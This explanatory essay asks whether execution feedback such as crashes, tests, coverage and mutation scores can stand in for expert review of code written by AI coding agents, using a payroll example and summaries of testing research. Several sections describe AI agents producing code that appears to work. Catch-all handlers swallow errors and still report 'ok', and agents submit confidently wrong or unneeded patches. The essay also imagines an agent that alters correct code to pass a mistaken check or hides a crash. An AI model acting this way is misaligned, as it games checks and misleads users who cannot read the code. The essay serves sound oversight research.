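# When execution feedback can stand in for expert oversight of AI-written code

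## How a mistake in code becomes visible

Execution feedback is any signal that comes from compiling, running, testing or mechanically checking a program, without a person reading its code. Examples include a crash, a failed test, a mismatch between two programs that should agree, and a proof that a checking tool accepts. Programmers have long used such signals alongside reading code. Whether the signals are enough on their own has become a practical question because of coding agents, which are AI models that repeatedly write and edit code, run commands and read the results. Agents now write more code than people can read, and many of the people who ask for it don't know how to read it.

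Expert oversight usually means that someone with programming expertise reads the code and judges it. A non-expert here is anyone without programming expertise. Non-experts may still have domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the task the code serves, such as a firm's overtime rules. Whether execution feedback can stand in for the expert depends on which mistakes it exposes and how much a non-expert must already know to use it.

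### The payroll script

A payroll clerk asks a coding agent for a script that reads a week's timesheets and calculates each employee's pay. The rule is $20 an hour, and 1.5 times that for hours above 40 in a week. An employee who works five 9-hour days has worked 45 hours, so the script should return 40 × $20 + 5 × $30 = $950. The clerk knows the rule well but cannot read the code.

The agent could make any of these five mistakes, among many others:

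- Blank-cell crash: the script stops with an error when a timesheet has an empty cell.
- Whole-week overtime: once an employee passes 40 hours, the script applies the overtime rate to every hour of the week, and the 45-hour week pays $1,350.
- Daily overtime: the script counts overtime above 8 hours a day instead of above 40 a week. Five days of 9 hours still pay $950, because one extra hour on each of five days makes the same five overtime hours. Days of 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 hours pay $860, and the right answer is $800.
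- Skipped rows: the script passes over any row it cannot read and prints no message. If an employee types "9h" for one of the five 9-hour days, the script counts 36 hours and pays $720.
- Exposed file: every figure is right, but the script saves the pay file where anyone can open it.

The blank-cell crash is an overt failure, meaning that the program stops, prints an error or never finishes. The clerk can see that something went wrong without knowing anything about payroll. With the other four mistakes, the script finishes and produces a tidy file. If that file is wrong but still passes the clerk's checks, the result is a silent failure. The daily overtime mistake is especially hard to catch. Some places, including California, require overtime pay above 8 hours a day, so an agent could arrive at the rule innocently, and the most natural test week gives the right total.

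### The oracle problem

To know that $1,350 is wrong, the clerk needs a source for the correct figure, $950. Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a program's output for a given input is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978), which examines when testing can prove a program correct and how often different ways of testing reveal errors in practice. In a 1981 text, quoted in DevelopSense's *Give Us Back Our Testing* (2015), Howden wrote that testing requires "an external mechanism" for checking output, and gave as examples tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements. The clerk's $950, worked out on paper, is a hand-calculated value. The mechanism has to be external because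 a figure produced by the script can't be evidence that the script is right.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining an oracle that is both reliable and practical to use. Barr and colleagues point out that researchers spent nearly four decades developing automatic ways to generate test inputs, with considerable success, but that this work doesn't establish what the program should do with those inputs. For example, a computer can quickly generate ten thousand timesheets to test a payroll program, but someone must still specify the correct pay for each one.

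Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) describes the extreme case, in which people write a program "in order to determine the answer in the first place" and nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Payroll is a milder case. The clerk can work out any single week by hand, but wants a script to avoid doing it for the whole staff every Friday. The clerk's hand calculations can therefore serve as an oracle, but only for a handful of checks.

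Oracles can also be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes as a myth the idea of a tool that simply tells you whether a program passed, because anyone who relies on it can make either of the two classic errors of decision theory, the miss and the false alarm. In testing, a miss is a false pass, where the check accepts a wrong program, and a false alarm is a false failure, where the check rejects a correct one. If the clerk checks only that a 45-hour week pays more than $900, the faulty script that applies the overtime rate to the whole week pays $1,350 and passes. If the clerk instead misremembers and requires the pay to be no more than $900, the correct script fails.

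Barr and colleagues compare the oracle a tester actually has, *D*, with an imaginary oracle, *G*, that always gives the right verdict. *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)* for every run *a* of the program, so that everything it accepts is correct. It is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)* for every run, so that it accepts everything correct. A false pass breaks soundness and a false failure breaks completeness. Real oracles cannot in general have both properties. They are also usually partial, giving a verdict on some runs and none on others. *G* is unavailable for all but trivial programs, so a tester rarely learns how often *D* is wrong.

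For a non-expert, a false pass is worse than a false failure because nobody looks again after it, while a false failure at least prompts a second look. A false failure can still do harm, because an agent told to make the check pass may alter a correct script to satisfy a mistaken check.

DevelopSense makes the more basic complaint that the 1981 definition reduced testing to comparing outputs with expected results. It calls this comparison "checking", which a machine can do alone, and contrasts it with the investigation that a doctor or a cook would recognise as testing. The complaint is valid here, because comparing pay figures will not reveal the exposed file when no figure is wrong. But checking is easy to repeat each time an agent changes the code, so we have to rely heavily on it if nobody reads the result.

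### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by how the tester obtains an oracle. Of these, 317 concerned specified oracles, 245 derived oracles and 76 implicit oracles. The remaining 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge.

A specification is any inspectable statement of what a program should do, in ordinary or formal language. A specified oracle compares the program's behaviour with a formal specification. One example is an assertion, a true-or-false condition placed in the code and evaluated as it runs. The survey credits the idea to Alan Turing, who wanted the developer to write the assertions and a different person, the tester, to check them. The main weakness of specified oracles is that a formal specification seldom exists. Where one does, it may leave out behaviour that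 matters, or describe results so abstractly that a tester struggles to compare them with the program's output.

Derived oracles draw on another artefact, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program, a known relation between the outputs of several runs, or a reference program (a separate program whose output the tester takes as correct). The tester does not have to write a formal specification, but any errors in the artefact carry over to the oracle. Daikon, one tool in this class, observes a program as it runs and proposes rules that seem always to hold. Many of these rules are incorrect or irrelevant, and someone has to remove them. In one experiment that the survey reports, people misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

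An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that holds for nearly all programs, such as the knowledge that a crash is nearly always an error. There are exceptions, such as a tool built to find crashes, which may crash on purpose. An implicit oracle is the obvious first check for a non-expert because it requires neither domain knowledge nor a specification. For the same reason, it can't show whether a program handles overtime correctly.

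Human oracles cover what is left: the clerk looks at a payslip and decides whether it is right.

### What a verdict rests on

The 2015 survey predates language models that can write a test or judge whether an output looks correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026) update its classification in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*. They screened 2,436 records and found 83 peer-reviewed studies in which a language model writes, validates or acts as a test oracle. Four fifths of these studies date from 2025 or later.

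The review classifies each oracle by the source of its authority, meaning what one would point to if somebody challenged the verdict. In its example, a function that checks for leap years returns "no" for 1900. To show that this is correct, one tester might point to the calendar rule, another to a second program that gives the same answer, and a third only to a language model's judgment. All three might write the same line of test code. The review distinguishes seven sources of authority, and the table gives an equivalent of each for the payroll script and the number of studies that rest mainly on it.

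| Source of authority | Equivalent for the payroll script | Class in the 2015 survey | Studies (of 83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rule: 1.5 times the rate above 40 hours a week | Specified, widened to include ordinary language | 35 |
| Current implementation | Whatever the script pays today | Derived | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | A model's opinion of a pay figure, with no rule to consult | None | 17 |
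| A person | The clerk's verdict on a payslip | Human | 7 |
| Reference program | The payroll package the firm used before | Derived | 5 |
| Earlier version | Last month's version of the script | Derived | 2 |
| Implicit signal | A crash | Implicit | 0 |

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the review selected studies. A crash is visible without help from a language model, so the review did not include studies that rely on crashes alone.

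The model's own knowledge is a new kind of oracle, and it isn't tied to any source outside the model. Mughal and Bilal observe that such an oracle can be wrong without any signal that it is. For example, a model that learned both weekly and daily overtime rules in training, but is given neither, could accept $860 for the uneven week.

The review counts a rule as a specification if it is written down in a form that people can inspect, even if a model wrote it. A rule that stays in the model's weights belongs to this source instead. For a non-expert, this is probably the most useful distinction in the scheme. A clerk who reads "overtime starts after 8 hours in a day" can object at once, but has no way to object if the model applies that rule without writing it down.

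Mughal and Bilal also distinguish the source of a verdict from the mechanism that produces it. In 22 of the studies, a language model acts as judge. It bases its verdict on a specification in eight of them and on its own knowledge in nine; the other five are divided among people's criteria, an earlier version and the current code. Knowing that an AI checked the code is therefore not enough to know what its verdict was based on.

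Of the 83 studies, 42 reach a verdict without a specification. According to the review, a few missed studies could turn this bare majority into a minority. The review also did not measure error rates by source, so the claim that the source limits how far a verdict can be trusted is conceptual. A bad specification can be less reliable than a good reference program. Only 13 of the studies planted faults in a program to find out whether the oracle caught them, while 52 judged an oracle by its resemblance to one already known to be good. Resemblance is weak evidence, because a mistake has to get through several stages before any oracle can catch it.

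### From the faulty line to the failed check

Testers call the mistake in the code a fault and distinguish it from its consequences. In lecture slides from George Mason University, an error is an incorrect internal state that a fault produces, and a failure is incorrect behaviour visible from outside. In the 1980s, Morell, Offutt and others worked out how a fault leads to an error and an error to a failure. Li and Offutt later added a final step, because automated tests often do not examine the part of the output that is wrong. The full chain has four steps, which the skipped-rows mistake can illustrate.

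First, the run must reach the faulty line. The code that handles unreadable rows runs only when a timesheet contains one, so a test on clean timesheets never reaches it. Second, the program's state must become wrong. When the script skips the "9h" entry, its running total is 36 hours instead of 45. If the employee had typed "0h" for a day off, skipping the row would not have changed the total. Third, the error must reach the output. Here the payslip shows $720, but if this employee had a guaranteed weekly minimum of $1,000, it would show the right amount anyway. Fourth, the oracle must flag the difference, so someone or something must compare the $720 with a better figure.

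An input triggers a fault when the output differs from the correct one, which takes the first three steps. The test detects the fault only if its oracle flags the difference. The probability of detection is the product of the four steps, each conditional on the one before:

P(detected) = P(line reached) × P(state wrong, given reached) × P(output wrong, given wrong state) × P(flagged, given wrong output)

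If a test reaches the faulty line with probability 0.9, and the remaining three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the chance of detection is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.09. The test misses the fault 91 times in 100, even though no single probability is very low. The first three steps all occur 36 times in 100, but in 27 of those cases the last step fails and the fault goes undetected.

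The product also shows which improvements would help most. Making sure that the test always reaches the line raises the chance of detection from 0.09 to 0.10, while using an oracle that flags every wrong output raises it to 0.36. Ten independent tests of the original quality would catch the fault about 61% of the time, but tests are seldom independent. If all ten compare pay figures and the fault is the exposed file, the last factor is zero for every test, and adding more tests of the same kind would not help.

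In *Ripples of a Mutation*, Du, Palepu and Jones (2024) measured the chain by making 43,577 small artificial changes to ten open-source Java projects and following the effects through 1.1 million test runs, all of which reached the altered code. In one of their examples, a subscription account holds $10. The program charges the $10 monthly fee and marks the member as active. The altered version, which replaces the condition "balance below zero" with "balance zero or below", then cancels the membership. The test still passes because it checks only that the charge went through and that the balance is now zero, not whether the member is still active.

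Across the ten projects, the altered code left the program in a wrong state in 64% to 94% of runs. The wrong state lasted to the end of the test in 85% to 93% of those runs. When it did, the test failed in 60% to 95% of runs in nine projects, but in fewer than a third in the tenth, a library for reading keyboard input. The tests came from the projects' developers, and in many runs the test could have checked the wrong state but didn't.

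Baral and Offutt (2019), in *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests*, found that tests written by people triggered faults without detecting them much more often. They studied two programs with five faults each, and replaced each test's oracle with one that compared the entire output. If the original test passed and the modified one failed, the original had triggered the fault but missed it, and they called it blind. One program scheduled retakes of university quizzes, and its faults were mistakes its developers had made. The other printed a monthly calendar, and most of its faults were planted. Each row below counts every test once for each of the five faults.

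| Who wrote the tests | Tests × faults | Line reached | State wrong | Output wrong | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, quiz scheduler | 685 | 397 | 27 | 27 | 8 |
| Students, calendar | 920 | 627 | 164 | 163 | 116 |
| Professionals, quiz scheduler | 70 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 1 |

The students' overall detection rate for the quiz scheduler was about 1%. Most of the loss occurs between the second and third columns of counts, where only 27 of 397 runs of a faulty line put the program in a wrong state. Four of the five faults concerned weeks without classes, so a test whose dates include no such week runs the faulty code harmlessly. Daily overtime is likewise harmless on five days of 9 hours. Du and colleagues measured 64% to 94%, and the kind of fault probably accounts for much of the difference. A random change to an instruction tends to spoil something whenever it runs, while a misunderstood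 rule causes errors only in cases where the two readings of the rule differ. If so, experiments with planted faults make detection look easier than it is for the mistakes a clerk should worry about.

One of the five faults in the calendar program made it crash on invalid input, and all 63 tests that triggered this fault detected it. The other four produced a wrong calendar without crashing. Tests triggered these faults 100 times and detected them 53 times.

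Programming expertise did not keep people in these experiments from missing faults they had triggered. The professionals, a mix of developers and full-time testers at a software company, triggered faults 14 times and detected one. In an earlier and equally small study that Baral and Offutt report, undergraduates flagged 26 of the 30 failures their tests caused, while full-time testers flagged 8 of 17. Baral and Offutt guess that this is because students now learn test automation in class, while many professionals learned it on the job.

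They give several reasons why the tests missed the faults. Some writers did not know how to capture the program's printed output, and one wrote no assertions at all. Others misunderstood the requirements. One expected the scheduling period to end on March 14, the same date the faulty program gave, although a week without classes should have moved the end to March 21. A payroll clerk might well do better than a programmer at avoiding such misunderstandings, because the clerk knows the payroll rules. But several people ran the faulty program and copied its output into the test as the expected answer, including an August with 30 days. Some of them assumed that the code was correct and that testing was only meant to make sure it did not crash. Their tests compared the program with its own output, as a clerk's test would if the agent filled in the expected pay by running the script.

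## Crashes, exceptions and completed runs

Some of Baral and Offutt's participants had in mind tests that check only for crashes. Such tests take little effort because nobody needs to know the right answer. Checking for compiler errors, time-outs or a completed run takes just as little effort. A coding agent receives all these signals as it works, and most users can recognise them too.

### What each signal exposes

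A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and rejects it if it breaks the rules of the language. Many of those rules concern types, which are kinds of value such as numbers, text or dates. Compilers reliably expose values of the wrong type, calls to functions the model has invented, and missing imports (the lines that load a library the program uses). Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models had written them in four languages to solve programming-contest problems. Missing imports made up 57% of the compile errors in C++, while in Java and Rust the most common error was a mismatched type, at 43% in each. Most of these models were small, and the simplest mistakes may be becoming less common. Gemini 2.0 Flash left out a needed import 532 times in C++, but the newer GPT-oss-120b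 did so only once.

A type check can't detect a wrong value of the right type. A type is a set of permitted values, and the check establishes only that a value belongs to the set. $950 and $1,350 are both amounts of money, so both pass the check. A programmer can define narrower types, for instance to stop the script from adding hours to dollars. But a type that accepted $950 for the 45-hour week and rejected $1,350 would have to include the overtime rule, and someone would have to supply that rule correctly.

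An exception is an error that a running program raises when it can't carry out an instruction, such as turning a blank cell into a number. Unless the code handles the exception, the program stops. Python, a likely language for the payroll script, does much of its checking only while the program runs. If the agent called a nonexistent function in the code that handles unreadable rows, Python would raise an exception only when it reached that line, so a week of clean timesheets would run without trouble. What counts as an error also varies by language. Python's usual conversion to a number raises an exception on "9h", while a standard C function, *atof*, returns 9 for "9h" and 0 for "nine" without an error.

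Memory checkers matter most in languages such as C and C++, where a program can read past the end of a list and keep running with whatever data is there. The widely used checker AddressSanitizer builds extra checks into the program and stops it when it touches memory it shouldn't, which turns some silent failures into crashes. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) tested it with fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. The fuzzers caught more planted faults with AddressSanitizer than without it, but the paper argues that they would catch many more with better oracles, the checks that decide whether a program behaved correctly.

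A time-out stops a program that runs past a set limit. It catches endless loops, though no general method can distinguish an endless loop from a slow program. The limit is a guess about how long a correct program should need, and if it is too short, some correct programs fail. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), allowing ten times as long raised the share of hard combinatorial problems that 12 models solved only from 28.5% to 31.9%, so correct programs that needed more time accounted for few of the failures.

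A completed run, then, is evidence that none of these alarms went off on this particular input.

### How much a crash-only check finds

A null oracle is a check that passes any run that doesn't crash. Shrestha and Rutherford (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Assertions as Oracles*, measured one on seven core Java classes and two sample programs with planted faults. Their tests exercised every branch of the code but had no expected answers. Measured per method, the null oracle caught less than 11% of the faults. Assertions that other people had already written into the code caught about 53% of the rest, for a total of a little under 60%.

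Li and Offutt (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, held the test inputs fixed and varied how much of the program's state the oracle checked. They concluded that testers should check more than exceptions, although checking more of the state did not always reveal more failures. *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, a later experiment with ten strategies, also found that checking only for exceptions was ineffective and that an oracle need not check the entire output. The largest gain seems to come from checking at least some expected values.

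The gain can be large in absolute terms. In *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), the tool EvoSuite added assertions to tests that had relied on runtime errors alone, and the tests then caught 9,814 more planted faults. EvoSuite had an advantage over the payroll clerk because it could take its expected values from the program before anyone planted a fault in it.

All of these figures come mainly or wholly from planted faults, and the crash-only share is probably even lower for a misunderstood rule. A random change to an instruction will sometimes make a program divide by zero or read past the end of a list, but code that calculates overtime above 8 hours a day does ordinary arithmetic, and no input would make it crash.

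### How AI-written programs fail

Recent studies of contest problems differ on how often failed programs produce an error rather than a wrong answer. Of GPT-4o's 199 failures in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), 183 were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, ten were crashes and six were compile errors. A Claude model's 115 failures included 80 wrong answers and 31 compile errors. The paper links these compile errors to badly formatted code in long step-by-step answers. Wrong answers were also the most common failure in *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), although compile errors were nearly as common for several models.

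*Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) found the opposite for open models, with compile errors the most common failure for every model. Compile errors made up a smaller share of the stronger models' failures, and crashes and wrong answers made up a larger share. Sayeedi and colleagues, whose 12 models included the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, also found many overt failures. Runtime errors accounted for 44% of failures on the harder half of their problems, and nearly half of those errors came from code that was malformed or cut short.

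Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the model could run its program before submitting it. Sayeedi and colleagues took one program per problem, so a file that broke off halfway counted as a failure. A coding agent would discover that on the first run. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents use runtime errors and test results to revise their code over repeated executions. *LACUNA* (2026), a system in which programs call an AI model to fill in missing code, uses a simple form of this loop: it sends each snippet to the compiler, and if the compiler rejects it, adds the error messages to the original request and asks the model again, up to a set number of attempts.

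Such a loop removes overt failures before the user sees anything, so most failures that reach the user are silent. *OmniCode* (2026) reports this pattern for a bug-fixing agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Incorrect fixes were its main failure, while missing, invalid and empty patches (sets of changes to existing code) made up a smaller share.

Getting rid of an error message is also much easier than getting the program right. Nogueira and colleagues gave models feedback on their failed programs and up to two more attempts. For six of the ten kinds of compile error, the new program passed all its tests in only 12% to 15% of cases. For undeclared variables, mismatched types and invented functions, the figure was 5% to 8%. A missing import takes one line to fix, whereas an undeclared variable may mean the model has failed to account for what the rest of the program does. Stronger models would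 do better, but the user could still conclude from a clean compile only that the error was gone.

### Construction-safety calculators

Contest problems come with known answers. Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, studied a case closer to the clerk's, in which people on building sites ask for small tools to check scaffolds, trenches and guardrails against US safety regulations. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 150 requests, 50 for each of three personas: a safety manager who cited regulations by number, a foreman who was rushed and informal, and a worker who left out essential measurements. Three other models each wrote a Python script for every request, and Uddin ran all 450 scripts with a five-second limit.

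| Model | Scripts | Ran | Ran, wrong safety logic | Ran, correct safety logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 150 | 102 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 150 | 142 | 80 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 150 | 140 | 58 | 82 |
| All | 450 | 384 | 174 | 210 |

About 85% of the scripts ran, and 45% of those had wrong safety logic. A user who knew these totals would give a script a 47% chance of being correct before running it (210 of 450) and should raise that only to 55% after seeing it run (210 of 384). GPT-4o mini's scripts ran most often and were correct least often, though the differences in correctness between pairs of models were small enough to be due to chance.

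One foreman asked whether scaffold planks would hold two men. The script compared the men's combined weight, 360 pounds, with a plank strength of 500 pounds and reported that the planks were safe. The regulation requires planks to hold four times the intended load, or 1,440 pounds. Another script correctly reported that a guardrail was too weak, but only because it assumed a fairly heavy worker. It never checked the rail against the legal minimum and would have approved the same rail for anyone under about 51 kilograms. The 174 failures therefore include scripts that gave the right verdict on the one example they ran.

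The 45% figure is rough. All three models were from their makers' small, cheap tiers, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The judge was again Gemini 3.1 Pro, which didn't have the text of the regulations and relied on what Mughal and Bilal call the model's own knowledge. Two software developers graded 90 of the scripts and agreed closely with the judge (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Neither developer was a safety specialist, so all three raters could have missed the same point of law, though Uddin, an authorised trainer in the regulations, checked the published examples against the text.

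The prompt also shaped the results, because it forbade scripts from asking the user for input and instructed the models to fill in realistic values for anything missing. Scripts relied on invented site measurements in 65% of the safety manager's cases, 82% of the foreman's and 87% of the worker's. These rates were measured under those instructions, and a model free to ask about the soil in a trench might well do so.

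### Five runs of the same agent

The most visible sign that a coding agent has finished is that it hands in a patch. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compared that signal with correctness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Four models each attempted every task five times, starting afresh each time. A run counted as submitted if the agent handed in a patch, and as resolved if the patch then passed the project's tests.

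| Model | Runs submitted | Runs resolved | Tasks with five patches, all failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so the fact that it had submitted one didn't help predict whether the patch was right. Gemini often ran out of steps without submitting anything, so a submission from it was better evidence of a correct patch, and about 71% of its submissions passed. The resolved rates are out of date because these models are no longer the strongest and Mehta gave them only a minimal command-line setup. A user of a newer agent that always submits still couldn't tell from a submission whether the patch was right, though fewer of its patches would be wrong.

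Running the agent again can reveal an error if the answers differ, but GPT-5 often failed the same task on every run. It failed all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks, and those tasks account for 95 of its roughly 139 failed runs. If each run had failed at random with a 56% chance, GPT-5 would have failed all five on 0.56⁵ ≈ 5.5% of tasks, or fewer than three.

Mehta found that the failed patches for a task also resembled each other. On a scale where 1 means identical text, GPT-5's failed patches averaged 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks. Some resemblance is expected, because two patches for one bug tend to change the same part of the same file. A case from Astropy, an astronomy library, is more persuasive. The library was converting a certain kind of data without telling the user, and the correct fix was to remove the four lines that did it. Claude kept the conversion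 in all five runs and added a warning about a future change. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times.

Repeated runs expose errors that vary between runs. If the task's wording is easy to misread, the same misreading will tend to recur, and five matching patches may then look like confirmation. All four models failed eight of the tasks on every run. Agreement between different programs can be better evidence, but only to the extent that they aren't based on the same misreading.

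Asking the agent to think first did not help much either. When Mehta had the agent state its understanding of the bug before editing, the resolved rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude. When GPT-5 was told to write a failing test first, its resolved rate was 44.0%, though the number of tasks with five failing patches fell from 19 to 16.

Some problems can be detected from the record of a run without knowing the correct answer. A simple detector for repeated commands caught every task on which Gemini never submitted, and raised no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5. This helps spot stuck agents, but it doesn't find wrong patches. Shorter runs tended to have more silent failures, but the correlation (−0.26) was too weak for judging a single patch.

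Mehta also gave the agents bug reports for bugs that he had already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, yet every model edited the code in 60% to 90% of its runs. This test covered only ten tasks, but it suggests that a submitted patch is poor evidence that the code even needed fixing.

### Code that hides its own failures

A program can also hide an error that would otherwise crash it. Most languages let a programmer wrap instructions in a "try" block and attach a handler that runs if one of them raises an exception. *CatchAll* (2026), a system that writes handlers automatically, is designed to produce ones that name the specific error and let the program recover or stop safely. A catch-all handler, by contrast, treats every kind of error the same way. If it does nothing, or supplies a default value and carries on, the program has swallowed the exception.

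Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, describes a function that tries to save some data and then reports the status "ok". If saving fails, the handler logs a note and still reports "ok", so every run looks successful to anyone who doesn't read the log. A broad handler can also hide errors its writer didn't anticipate. In *LACUNA*, a handler around one request to the model also catches failures from any requests nested inside it, related or not.

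Parris tested whether AI-written code does this more often, using a scanner that checks a program's text against fixed rules. He compared 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 human files matched by language and size. The scanner reported 263 exception-handling problems in the AI files and 185 in the human files, about 1.4 times as many. In an earlier comparison of 300 files from each group, the counts were 61 and 43.

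The excess did not extend to fallbacks scattered through the code, another way of hiding failures, where the matched files were nearly level at 33 and 35. Parris built the scanner himself to look for the patterns he expected, and it can't distinguish harmful handlers from deliberate ones. The files may also differ in purpose, since matching by size and language doesn't control for that. The evidence supports a moderate excess of swallowed exceptions in AI-written code, though human programmers evidently write many of them too.

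Parris's explanation is that training rewards code that appears to work. If raters or automatic checks penalise a crash more than a degraded result, a model may learn to write code that avoids crashing. This is plausible, but Parris did not test it; he proposes comparing models before and after training on human feedback. The behaviour is also not universal. Only 16% of Uddin's scripts, and 3% of those from GPT-4o mini, contained any error handling.

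An agent can also be made to remove code that hides failures. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose code for collecting flint switched to a cruder way of digging when the usual one was unavailable, which hid the failure from the rest of the system. The revised code has no fallback and reports the failure, so the system can respond to it.

### What the payroll clerk would see

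Only one of the five payroll mistakes, the blank-cell crash, triggers any of these warnings. The script saves the exposed file successfully, but to the wrong place. It applies the overtime rate to the whole week, so it pays $1,350 for the same 45-hour week every time the clerk runs it. The skipped rows could well come from a swallowed exception, with a catch-all handler skipping the "9h" row without a message.

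The agent may soon hide the blank-cell crash. Suppose an employee's timesheet shows four 9-hour days and a blank Friday. The script crashes, and the agent reads the error and makes the quickest repair, which is to count blanks as zero. The script now finishes and calculates pay of $720. That is correct if the employee took Friday off. If the employee worked 9 hours and forgot to record them, the correct pay is $950, and the repair has removed the only sign that somebody needed to ask about Friday.

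The clerk can prevent this without reading any code by telling the agent that the script must stop and name any row with a blank or unreadable entry. The clerk can then check whether the agent complied by putting a blank and a "9h" into a copy of last week's timesheets and running the script.

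## Tests with expected answers written by people

Running the script on a blank cell or a "9h" shows whether it stops when it should, but doesn't reveal a tidy payslip with the wrong amount. To catch that, someone has to state the right amount. Programmers do this with tests, short pieces of code that pair an input with an expected answer. The clerk can give the agent both in plain words and ask it to write the test.

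### From input to verdict

A test hands the program an input, runs it, compares the output with the stated answer and reports a pass or a failure. Suppose the clerk's first test is the week of five 9-hour days, with $950 as the answer. This test catches the whole-week overtime mistake and misses the daily one, while a test of the uneven week does the opposite:

| Script | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 hours (answer: $950) | 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 hours (answer: $800) |
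|---|---|---|
| Correct | $950, pass | $800, pass |
| Whole-week overtime | $1,350, fail | $800, pass |
| Daily overtime | $950, pass | $860, fail |

The uneven week adds up to exactly 40 hours, so the whole-week mistake has no effect on it. The clerk needs both tests.

The clerk can work out which weeks separate weekly from daily overtime without seeing any code. If h₁ to h₅ are the hours worked on the five days, the two rules give these overtime hours:

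weekly = max(0, h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ + h₅ − 40)

daily = max(0, h₁ − 8) + max(0, h₂ − 8) + … + max(0, h₅ − 8)

The weekly and daily rules agree if no day is shorter than 8 hours, or if no day is longer. They differ whenever the week contains both a longer day and a shorter one, because a short day offsets a long one under the weekly rule but not under the daily rule. Testing one such week is enough to expose the mistake, but the clerk has to think of the daily rule first. A clerk who has run a payroll in California might think of it, but one who has only seen weekly overtime would probably test only five equal days.

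### Old behaviour and new requests

Suppose the firm later decides to pay double on public holidays, and the clerk asks the agent to add the rule. A test for the new rule, using a week with a holiday in it, should fail on the current script and pass once the agent has made the change. If it passes before the change, it isn't testing the new rule. The two overtime tests now serve as regression tests, which check that new code hasn't broken old behaviour. They should pass both before and after the change.

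SWE-bench grades coding agents with both kinds, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Each task pairs a real bug report with the tests that accompanied the developers' fix. These tests are hidden from the agent while it works, and its patch must pass all of them.

Regression tests can also preserve old mistakes. If the clerk copies the expected pay from a script that already counts overtime by the day, the test will fail any agent that corrects the rule. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about expected answers copied from a faulty program in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks. They also describe an experiment in which a repair tool received extra tests of existing behaviour. New breakage decreased in 16 of the 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved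 in two cases and got worse in two. Regression tests seem to reduce new breakage, as intended, but someone still has to write the expected answer for the new request.

### Coverage and mutation score

Programmers use several measures to judge whether they have enough tests. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that the tests take. Suppose the correct script works as follows:

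1. Set pay to hours × $20.
2. If hours are above 40, add (hours − 40) × $10.

A test of a 45-hour week executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. But the decision in the second step has two outcomes, and the test covers only one of them, so branch coverage is 50%. Adding a test of a 30-hour week, with an expected answer of $600, raises branch coverage to 100%.

Mutation testing asks whether the tests would notice if the code were different. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The altered copies are called mutants, and many of the planted faults in the experiments above were of this kind. The mutation score, in the definition that Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, use, is the number of mutants that fail at least one test divided by the number of all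 mutants. Five mutants of the payroll script give these results:

| Change to the second step | 45 hours (answer: $950) | 30 hours (answer: $600) | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract instead of add | $850 | $600 | First test |
| "Below 40" instead of "above 40" | $900 | $500 | Both tests |
| "hours + 40" instead of "hours − 40" | $1,750 | $600 | First test |
| No condition, so the step always applies | $950 | $500 | Second test |
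| "40 or above" instead of "above 40" | $950 | $600 | Neither test |

The 45-hour test alone catches three of the five mutants, a score of 60%, and both tests together catch four, a score of 80%. No test could catch the last mutant, because at exactly 40 hours the step adds zero and the pay is the same. Testers call this an equivalent mutant, and such mutants are one reason a good set of tests can score below 100%.

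The daily overtime script is the same program applied to each day, with 8 in place of 40. When it is tested on five days of 9 hours and five days of 6 hours, with the same five changes, every figure in the table matches the correct script's, including 100% branch coverage and an 80% mutation score. These two measures show how thoroughly the tests examine the existing code. They can't show that the code follows the wrong rule, so an agent's report of full coverage should not reassure the clerk that overtime is calculated correctly.

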